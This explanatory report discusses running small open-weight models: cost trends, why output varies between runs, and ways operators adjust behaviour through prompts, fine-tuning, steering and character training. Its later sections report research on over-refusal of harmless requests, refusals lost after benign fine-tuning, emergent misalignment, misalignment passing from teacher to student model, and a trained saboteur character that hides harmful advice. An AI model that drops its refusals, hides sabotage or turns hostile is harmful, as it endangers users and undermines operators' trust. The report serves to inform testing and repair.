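Small open models benefit too, because work that once needed a frontier model soon needs much less computation. Given the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI estimated, a firm can download a better model each year and do more with the gaming graphics card it already owns.

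Buying new hardware becomes riskier, though, because the service bill it avoids keeps shrinking. If that bill falls by 47% per quarter, the $2,000 card still pays for itself in under three months when it is in constant use. At 10 million tokens a month, it never pays for itself, because the total future savings are less than $400.

Routing also saves less as large models get cheaper. If the price of an attempt by the large model fell 13-fold, from $0.020 to about $0.0015, the system in the earlier example would cost more than sending every task to the large model, unless the small model's attempts also became cheaper. An employee's time would cost the same, so a $1 repair would equal the price of about 650 large-model attempts instead of 50.

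## Whether running one's own model makes its output repeatable

An organisation that runs its own model can keep the weights unchanged, but weights alone don't determine the output. Suppose an auditor asks a bank to rerun an old alert through the agent that reviews suspicious payments. The bank can show that it still has the same weights, but the agent may not write the same text as before. It may word its reasons differently and still escalate the alert. It may also repeat a decision that was wrong the first time.

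Even with the same weights, a model's text and decisions can vary with the settings, software, hardware and tools. Getting the same decision each time also does not show that it is correct.

### Why a fixed model can give different answers

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws at random, and less probable tokens come up more often. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the draws repeat. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only this randomness. The probabilities themselves can still change slightly from run to run.

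They change because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect a sum. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 again leaves 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. The example comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*

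A GPU splits a model's long sums into parts and adds up the results. The split can depend on how many requests the GPU is processing together. On a busy server, the same request lands in batches of different sizes, so its sums come out slightly differently each time, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes. Usually this has no visible effect, because one token is clearly the most probable. But in one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% in one run, while in another run "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

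Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. According to Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, all the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 another. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that hosted models vary mainly because server load changes, and that servers without GPUs have the same problem. The output of mixture-of-experts models can also vary because the experts a token goes to can depend on the other requests in the batch (*DiFR*, 2025).

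A laptop with one user always processes a batch of one, which removes the main cause of varying output. A company server shared by many employees doesn't have this advantage. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests of SGLang, a free program for serving models. When the batches around a prompt varied, Qwen3-8B produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials at temperature zero. It produced only one in SGLang's "deterministic" mode, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch.

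That mode made the model about 34% slower on average, and when released, the mode worked only with dense models. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and for work that has to be reproducible. Output could also vary when the software reused stored calculations for a prompt that began like an earlier one. This could affect a single user too, so an organisation that needs identical text should test for it even on a laptop.

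### The IBM study of financial tasks

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about American banks' annual reports, writing client messages in a fixed format, and writing database queries. They ran each model 16 times on each task at each temperature setting, and counted outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table shows the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

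| Model | Where it ran | Report questions | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Local computer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | IBM's cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | IBM's cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 56% | 87.5% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | IBM's cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The study concludes that larger models are less repeatable and recommends models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Its results don't show that size is the cause. Llama has about nine times as many parameters as the two smallest models, yet it matched their repeatability on two of the three tasks. At a temperature of 0.2, Llama and Qwen each produced only 56% identical outputs on the report questions. Mistral Medium was less consistent than Llama, although the study lists it as smaller.

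The evidence that size affects repeatability therefore comes mostly from gpt-oss-120b, which also differs from the smallest models in being a mixture-of-experts model and reasoning at length before it answers. The longer output gives small differences more chances to change a token. The model's consistency on database queries was also higher at a temperature of 0.2 (31%) than at zero (12.5%). With 16 runs the difference may be chance, but it suggests that the temperature setting had little to do with the variation.

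The models also ran on different servers. Granite was perfectly consistent on IBM's cloud, so a shared service doesn't always produce variation. But two models on the same cloud may run on different numbers of GPUs, with different amounts of other traffic. Khatchadourian and Franco list the provider's batching and caching among the limitations of their results.

The 100% result is also based on only 16 identical outputs, so its 95% confidence interval extends from 80.6% to 100%. A model that gave a different output in one run out of twenty would have a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of producing 16 identical ones. A bank would need about 300 identical runs to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs differ, and that finding would apply only to the prompts it had tested.

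Small size alone does not make a model's output repeatable. Qwen3-8B's output varied in the LMSYS test, although the model is about the same size as the two that scored 100%. The IBM result shows that a bank can get identical text from a small model in some set-ups, but the bank should test its own.

### Later tests with agents

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up on agents, compared two models run on local hardware at temperature zero with the same seed. Each model handled 50 invented compliance alerts and 50 data errors eight times. Qwen2.5 7B made the same decision in all eight runs for 100% of the alerts and 94% of the data errors, while gpt-oss-20b did so for 86% and 84%.

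The less consistent model here is about a sixth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, so very large size can't explain its variation. Something about the gpt-oss models, or how the software runs them, may be responsible. Khatchadourian writes that the study can't separate the effects of model family, prompts, software and settings. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the output, it filled in a default, so some apparent agreement may come from repeated formatting failures.

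The study also shows why results with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Suppose an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. All its decisions will agree in 73% of sets of three runs (0.9³ + 0.1³), but in only 43% of sets of eight. The local models faced a stricter test because they had eight runs per case, while the cloud models had three.

A model can repeat a decision but reach it in a different way. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two closed models three times on similar cases in July 2026. The table shows how often, on average, a run matched the most common result for its case.

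| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. Its search for earlier fixes found a record of 50 similar cases in two runs, but in the third it used a slightly different term and found nothing. Some other differences were only in the wording of a free-text field, so an exact comparison overstates how much the agents' work varied. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found a similar pattern in 1,140 runs of six models, which mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied more in the inputs they gave those tools.

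Two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and one from the Qwen3.5 family, repeated every decision and tool call exactly over eight runs, apart from one case that Khatchadourian excluded because Qwen's output was malformed. These results can't be fairly compared with those of the closed models, which had to choose which tools to use and ran without a temperature setting. The small models did a different task, in which every case required the same four tools. The result suggests that an operator who wants repeatable behaviour should fix the steps in code where possible.

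Repeatable output can still be wrong. Another small model in the study, Granite 4.1 3B, was instructed to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two records. In all three runs, it chose to investigate a difference of 2,000 cents instead of escalating it.

### Consistency and size in the Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) studied the repeatability of outcomes rather than text. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Calibration and robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

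Their measure of consistency starts from p, the share of a task's runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

consistency of one task = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

and a model's score is the average over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Below half, the score rises again, and a task that fails in all five runs scores 1.

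A model that never completes any task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, while a model that completes every task four times out of five gets 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues defend separating consistency from success because an operator can find the tasks an agent always fails and send them elsewhere, but cannot do this if the agent fails on different tasks each time. The wholesaler, for example, could more easily manage an agent that fails on every invoice from one supplier than one that fails on a random tenth of all invoices.

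It is still hard to tell from this measure why small models score well. If they fail more tasks in every run, that alone will raise their consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this explanation for a related result, that some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks. A buyer could instead measure the share of tasks that a model completes in all five runs. A model that always fails would score 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task would score about 33% (0.8⁵).

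The study also provides little direct evidence about small open-weight models, because all 15 models it tested are closed. The smaller ones are cheaper products such as Claude 3 Haiku, and their developers don't publish parameter counts. The general-assistant tasks involve browsing the live web, which can change between runs. When the team combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the models' confidence estimates into one score, larger models were more reliable on average.

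### What fixed weights guarantee

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, raise the concern that a closed model may change while its name stays the same. They cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that comparison, because OpenAI no longer offers either version of that model.

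A user who runs an open-weight model avoids this problem and also knows that the only instructions or filters between the prompt and the model are those in the user's own harness. But weights on a public website can change or disappear, so Michaelov and colleagues advise users to record where and when they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if the licence allows it. They also recommend reporting the hardware and software, since both can affect the output.

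Closed services offer something similar through dated version names, but customers have to take the provider's word for what a name refers to. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented names that customers could fix to one version. None published information that would let an outsider check that the served model was the one described in its safety reports. DeepSeek has kept the name "deepseek-chat" available since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

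Abraham and Bucknall also point out that setting the temperature to zero reduces variation only while the model version stays the same, so it doesn't make an old result reproducible. An organisation with its own copy can check for itself whether the version has changed by comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one it recorded when it approved the model.

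Financial firms may have to account for a decision months or years later, and Khatchadourian and Franco treat identical output as a requirement for doing so. But much of an audit doesn't require running the model again. If the bank has stored the prompt, the tool results and the output, an auditor can see what the agent did and on what information, whether the model was open or closed. A rerun is useful for testing what the agent would have done if the facts had been different, such as whether it would have escalated the alert if the customer had lived in another country. This requires the old model, which a closed provider may have retired.

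To reproduce an agent's earlier run, a bank also needs the data the agent used. If the agent looks up a customer's risk rating today, it may get a different answer from the one it got last year. The bank can replay stored tool results instead, but in *Replayable Financial Agents* Khatchadourian warns that stored results aren't enough if the agent makes a request they don't cover. The replay software needs a rule for handling such requests.

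The stored records can also be wrong. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs. The records still matched one another perfectly because each lacked the same step. Comparing them with a second log, written as each tool finished, revealed every deletion. A bank could check for missing calls in the same way, by comparing the agent's log with the logs of the databases the agent queried.

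### The same weights on other machines and hosts

Moving a model to a different computer can change its answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, using two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the results varied between set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, when the models calculated in BF16. The figures are standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average.

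| Model | Variation in accuracy | Variation in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 points | 119 tokens |

All four models are about the same size, but the two that reason at length varied far more than the other two. This fits the suspicion that reasoning, rather than the number of parameters, explains part of gpt-oss-120b's poor result in the IBM study. Qwen2.5-7B gave 16 identical outputs in every IBM task, but here its accuracy changed with the hardware and batch size. A firm that has tested its model on one machine should test it again before moving it to another.

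Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the variation for Qwen2.5-7B is about half a problem. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy varied by 0.8 to 1.6 points for all four models. A firm comparing two models on a small test could mistake a difference of this size for a real improvement.

Calculating in 32-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation in accuracy on AIME, because rounding errors become too small to change which token ranks highest. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 would double the memory they need, so Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that stores them at 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation.

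Quantization to 4 bits happens once, before the model runs, so a quantized model can be as repeatable as the original even if its answers differ from the original's. The table doesn't show how much quantization changes the answers, because it compares ways of calculating with the same 16-bit weights. A 4-bit copy is in practice a new version, so a firm that approved the 16-bit model should rerun its tests on the copy it will use.

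Customers of hosted open-weight models may not know which version of the model they are getting. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven hosting companies and found that the main gaps in what they disclosed were about changes such as quantization and updates to the underlying model. A customer who chose an open model for its fixed weights can lose that benefit by using a host that doesn't say what it runs.

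Hosts differ in other ways that affect whether a task succeeds. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that services offering the same model differed in speed, the length of text they accepted, the request formats and settings they supported, and how they reported errors. An agent that works with one host may fail with another because a long document no longer fits, or because the host reports a failed request in a form the harness doesn't recognise.

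Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the hosts' answers were equally good. They work for QingCheng.AI, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, because its AI Ping service routes requests between them. AI Ping also supplied the data. A customer can check for differences by sending the same real tasks to each host several times and comparing both the text and the completed tasks.

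## How operators adjust a small model's behaviour, and what else changes

An operator who holds a model's weights can keep its behaviour fixed or change it. The methods range from giving a plain instruction to editing the numbers inside the model while it runs. Most work well on the intended task, even in models below 10 billion parameters. Fine-tuning often changes other behaviour too, and testing only the intended task won't reveal those changes.

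| Method | What the operator changes | Do closed services offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text placed before the conversation | Yes |
| Format restriction | Which tokens the software may pick | Yes, usually for common formats such as JSON |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | A small set of added weights | Many sell fine-tuning but keep the trained weights |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Depends on the provider's fine-tuning service |
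| Activation steering | Numbers inside the model as it runs | No |

*DataShield* (2026) describes fine-tuning services as common among mainstream providers. The customer uploads examples and pays to use the resulting model. Someone who trains an open-weight model can also choose the training method, save copies during training and examine the result.

### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the harness places before the user's messages, such as "You handle refunds for this shop. Decline other requests." It takes effect at once and doesn't change the weights, but small models don't always follow it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only questions in one field, such as medicine. It still answered 82% of questions from outside the field.

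They then tested a way to make the prompt count for more. For each token, the software runs the model twice, once with the operator's prompt and once with a general one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which the software later turns into a probability. The method exaggerates the difference between the two runs:

new logit = operator's logit + α × (operator's logit − general logit)

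Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 2.5 and "Sorry" 2.0 under the operator's prompt, compared with 3.0 and 0.5 under the general prompt. If these are the only two options, the model starts its reply with "Sorry" 38% of the time under the operator's prompt. With α = 1, the logit for "Sure" falls to 2.0 and the logit for "Sorry" rises to 3.5, so the model starts with "Sorry" 82% of the time.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the last row, a prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour (an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role) replaces the general prompt.

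| Setting | Relevant questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised unrelated questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt (α = 0) | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| α = 1 | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| α = 2 | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| α = 3, contrast with unwanted behaviour | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

With the general prompt, Llama rejected more than a quarter of relevant questions at α = 1 and over half at α = 2, although Dong and colleagues write that the models keep accepting relevant questions as α rises. A prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour avoids most of these rejections, but the model then accepts nearly all the disguised questions.

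The method also helped models follow instructions about length and layout. Across five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, setting α to 1 raised strict compliance by an average of about 3 points, while setting it to 2 lowered compliance again. The method roughly doubles the computation and needs the logits of every token, which closed services don't normally provide.

### Restricting the output format

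Software can also force a model's output into a fixed structure. At each step it works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and picks from the valid ones. If a refund agent's decision field allows only "refund", "reject" or "ask for photo", the agent can't write anything else there. The structure is certain to be valid unless a length limit cuts the output off.

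A format restriction would have removed the malformed output in Wang's home-care study without any training, but it couldn't have ensured that the decisions were correct. For example, software can require an order number to have four digits, but that doesn't ensure the order exists.

A model can nearly always produce a permitted label and still often choose the wrong one. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) reports results from Dialpad, which sells phone and customer-support software, for two versions of Qwen3-1.7B trained to label the outcome of customer calls. The first version produced a permitted label 96.8% of the time and the second 96.2%, but the first chose the right label for 76.2% of calls and the second for 54.6%. Even if a format restriction had turned every invalid label into a correct one, the second version would have reached only 58.4%.

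Restricting a model to fixed labels can also hide its uncertainty. A model that would have written "I can't tell from this call" has to pick a label, and the operator sees a normal-looking answer. Adding "unclear" to the permitted labels lets the model avoid guessing, though it may not use that label when it should.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. It takes much more memory than running the model, because the software also stores how each weight should change and running averages of those values from earlier steps. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model.

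LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs far less. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as W. The rank limits what training can change, because the added part can shift the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. The operator gets a small add-on file, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

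Laskar and colleagues compared both methods on 13 open models and eight customer-support tasks. For three of the models, the table shows the percentage of call outcomes each labelled correctly after training on 2,611 examples.

| Model | As released | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.9 | 73.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 84.1 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 49.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 |

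LoRA and full fine-tuning both improved every model by a wide margin. LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning in Qwen3.5 9B but fell well short of it in the other two models, so an operator can't assume that LoRA will be enough, even though it takes less compute.

Training can also make a model worse at the task it is trained on. On questions about a company's products, Qwen3.5 9B scored 47.8 as released, 42.1 after LoRA and 39.4 after full fine-tuning. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so it is a rough guide to quality. The model was trained on just 200 examples, all simulated, while experts wrote the test questions and answers. A shop that trains a model on simulated conversations could run into the same problem with real customers.

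### Tuned small models against larger general ones

After training on all the tasks together, Qwen3.5 9B outscored the closed models that Laskar and colleagues tested without training. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports a similar result for relation extraction, the task of finding facts such as who works for which company. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B averaged an F1 score of 0.821 on seven datasets, compared with 0.693 for GPT-5.4 and 0.662 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. F1 combines the share of reported relations that are right with the share of real relations that the model finds.

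The closed models received a list of the permitted relations but no examples of how each dataset's annotators had applied them. Part of the small model's lead probably comes from learning those habits. Learning them is still useful to a business with its own labelling rules, but a large model might catch up if its prompt explained the rules and gave examples.

The age of the comparison model also matters. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter model that passed 77.55% of a tool-use test, against 26% for ChatGPT. However, their comparison systems were far behind the frontier models of late 2026.

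Fine-tuning generally helps small models more than large ones. In *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on worked reasoning raised the share of database queries a small Qwen model got right from 36% to about 55%. The paper found fine-tuning largely unnecessary for Google's Gemini 2.5 and possibly harmful.

A trained model can also score well by relying on a shortcut. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA to recognise posts from a Reddit forum about anxiety. The trained model scored 0.812, about the same as the untrained closed model GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) and below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). But 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of conditions from the posts, the trained model's score fell by 25.4 points and GPT-5.6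 Luna's fell by 8.6.

The trained model relied on the keyword even more than a simple word-counting program did. A service meant to find people who haven't yet named their problem would therefore do worse with the trained model, although the two score equally on the ordinary test. Operators can run the same check by removing an obvious clue, such as a supplier's name on an invoice, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

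### Steering a model's activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Steering adds another list to it:

new h = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction that corresponds to a behaviour and α sets the strength. To find a direction for enthusiasm, for example, an operator can run the model on enthusiastic and flat replies, average the activations for each group and subtract the flat average from the enthusiastic one. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and the operator can turn it up, down or off between replies.

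Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared steering with prompting on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They set targets at three levels of detail, such as sounding enthusiastic (broad), using celebratory emphasis (narrower) and including the word "hooray" (most exact). GPT-4.1-mini graded how well each reply expressed the target, followed the user's request and read fluently. The table shows the combined grades for Google's Gemma 2 9B on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged across the study's personality, sentiment and language targets.

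| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Steering, trained direction | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Steering matched prompting on broad aims but did worse as the target became more specific. On the Qwen and Llama models, a prompt with three examples beat steering at all three levels. Raising the steering strength, α, strengthens the desired trait, but past a certain point the model follows requests less well and its text becomes less fluent. A prompt is therefore the better place to start for most operators, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

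The study tested one target at a time, in single replies to ordinary questions. It doesn't show whether either method lasts through a long conversation or works in an agent that calls tools.

### Training a character

A user may also try to talk a model out of its role. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training helps a model stay in character when this happens. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B eleven characters, including a humorous one, a poetic one and one devoted to human flourishing.

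For each character, the researchers wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered a set of prompts while following the statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without seeing them. Training then made replies like the larger model's more probable and the small model's usual replies less probable. In a second stage, the small model generated 10,000 descriptions of its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them. Both stages used LoRA at rank 64.

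Maiya and colleagues then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that had only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering held up better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained characters were the most stable on average. Xu and colleagues found prompting more effective, but that was when nobody was trying to undo it. A shop that wants a friendly tone can write a prompt, while a tutoring company whose pupils enjoy making the tutor break character has more reason to train the character into the model.

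Training a personality into a model can raise or lower its scores on apparently unrelated abilities. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, which is broadly true of the two benevolent characters they tested for it. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5%, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than 10 points.

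The same method produced a saboteur character that hides harmful suggestions in apparently helpful advice. The training procedure does not distinguish good characters from bad ones, so the result depends on who writes the ten statements.

### Losing refusals after harmless training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even if the new examples are harmless. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that study and later ones show that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken them. Filters for toxic training data can't prevent this, because the examples aren't toxic.

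*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
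| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The fully fine-tuned model lost 14 points on general knowledge after training on 100 examples, probably because the training steps were too large. An operator who ran any general test would notice the loss. Gentler settings might preserve more of the model's refusals.

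LoRA with 5,000 examples is the more worrying case for a business. The model kept nearly all its general knowledge, so it would still do well in most tests, but it answered seven times as many harmful requests as before. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose much less under the same training, from 7.3% to 9.1%. Training on a subject that isn't sensitive can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on school mathematics.

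Guo and colleagues think the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activation from a model that refused into the one that had stopped refusing restored 97% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero, and 50 refusals were enough after training on 5,000 harmless examples.

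Extra safety training before fine-tuning gave much less protection. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on 256 refusals, which cut its rate of harmful answers to zero, but full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 85.7%. Operators should therefore add refusals after the other training, or mix them into it, and then test the model again.

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, as *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes. A software company's support agent, for instance, has to be able to explain how to kill a process.

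### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Training a model on bad examples can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it expressed hostile views on other subjects, such as a wish to control humanity. GPT-4o is a closed model, so customers of a fine-tuning service face this risk too.

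Later studies disagree about how much training on insecure code or bad advice misaligns small models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code training on 12 open models. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice about cars, careers or education, and all of them became misaligned. After the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers to about 45% of test questions, up from under 5%. About 300 of the 5,900 examples were enough to produce the effect.

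The kind of training data probably explains most of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned. Many of the test questions ask for advice, for example about a pan of burning oil. A model trained to give bad career advice may simply be doing the same thing on a new subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated topic from task in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A model trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries.

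The training sets in these experiments were almost entirely bad examples, while a company's logs contain mostly good work and some mistakes. Mixing in ordinary material seems to help a lot. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were normal conversations, and only one of six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters became noticeably misaligned, with 18% of its answers harmful. The wholesaler's invoice model is therefore at low risk from a few faulty records, but a firm that trained an adviser model on one reckless salesperson's transcripts would be at much higher risk.

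Stopping training early can also help. With the insecure code, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop in time and keep at least 90% of the new skill. They could never do so with the medical advice, where the skill itself was giving harmful answers. Stopping early requires copies of the model saved during training, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide, so for GPT-4o they used a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

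Askin and colleagues found that further training on good examples reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whatever topic or task the examples covered. They also found that misalignment can spread unseen from one model to another. A student model trained by a misaligned teacher model on only harmless prompts picked up some of the misalignment, even when the student wrote all the text and the teacher only scored its words. The teacher and student started as copies of the same model, so the result may not apply to a business that trains Qwen on GPT's outputs, but it does matter to one that trains a new version of its model from the previous one.

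### Losing other skills

A model trained for one job often gets worse at others. When Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write chatbot replies, its score fell from 49.0 to 18.1 on question answering and from 38.2 to 14.4 on summaries. A model trained to output call-outcome labels scored below 5 on every writing task. This does no harm if each request reaches the right model, but a summary request routed to the labelling model will get a nearly useless response.

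Adding skills one after another is riskier. Qwen3 8B classified customers' intentions correctly 89.7% of the time as released and 99.5% after full fine-tuning. After three more rounds of full fine-tuning on other tasks, its accuracy fell to 25.9%. With LoRA throughout, its final accuracy was 78.6%. Training on all the tasks together avoided most of the loss, so a firm that may want to add a skill later should keep its old training examples.

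Averaging the weights of the trained and original models takes little compute and can partly restore performance on other jobs. For Qwen3.5 9B on Dialpad's own tasks, this raised scores on other jobs by 16.3 points and on the trained job by 1.7. For Qwen3 0.6B, it lowered the score on the trained job by 9.6 points and raised scores on other jobs by only 2.0, so the smallest models benefit least.

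### Whether easy adjustment gives dependable control

The best evidence that it does comes from the trained characters, which survived direct attempts to remove them, and from the repairs, in which ten refusals undid one kind of damage and good examples on almost any subject undid another. Someone who holds the weights can also restore an earlier copy if a change turns out badly.

The same training procedure doesn't always have the same side effects. Three of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned in one run and not in another, although only the random seed differed. An operator who tests one trained copy therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will behave the same way. Repairs also help only after someone has noticed the damage, and an ordinary test of the job wouldn't reveal the lost refusals or the reliance on the word "anxiety".

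Control is therefore about as dependable as the tests the operator runs after each change. For the shop's refund agent, these should cover real requests with the obvious clues removed, every other job the model does, harmful requests it should refuse, and harmless requests that sound alarming. A short test can detect a large change in behaviour. If a model's rate of harmful answers rose from 6% to 45%, as Llama's did, it would answer about 22 of 50 harmful requests instead of 3. A rise from 6% to 8% would add only one answer in 50, which the shop couldn't distinguish from chance.

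## Attacks, safeguards and responsibility when the deployer runs the model

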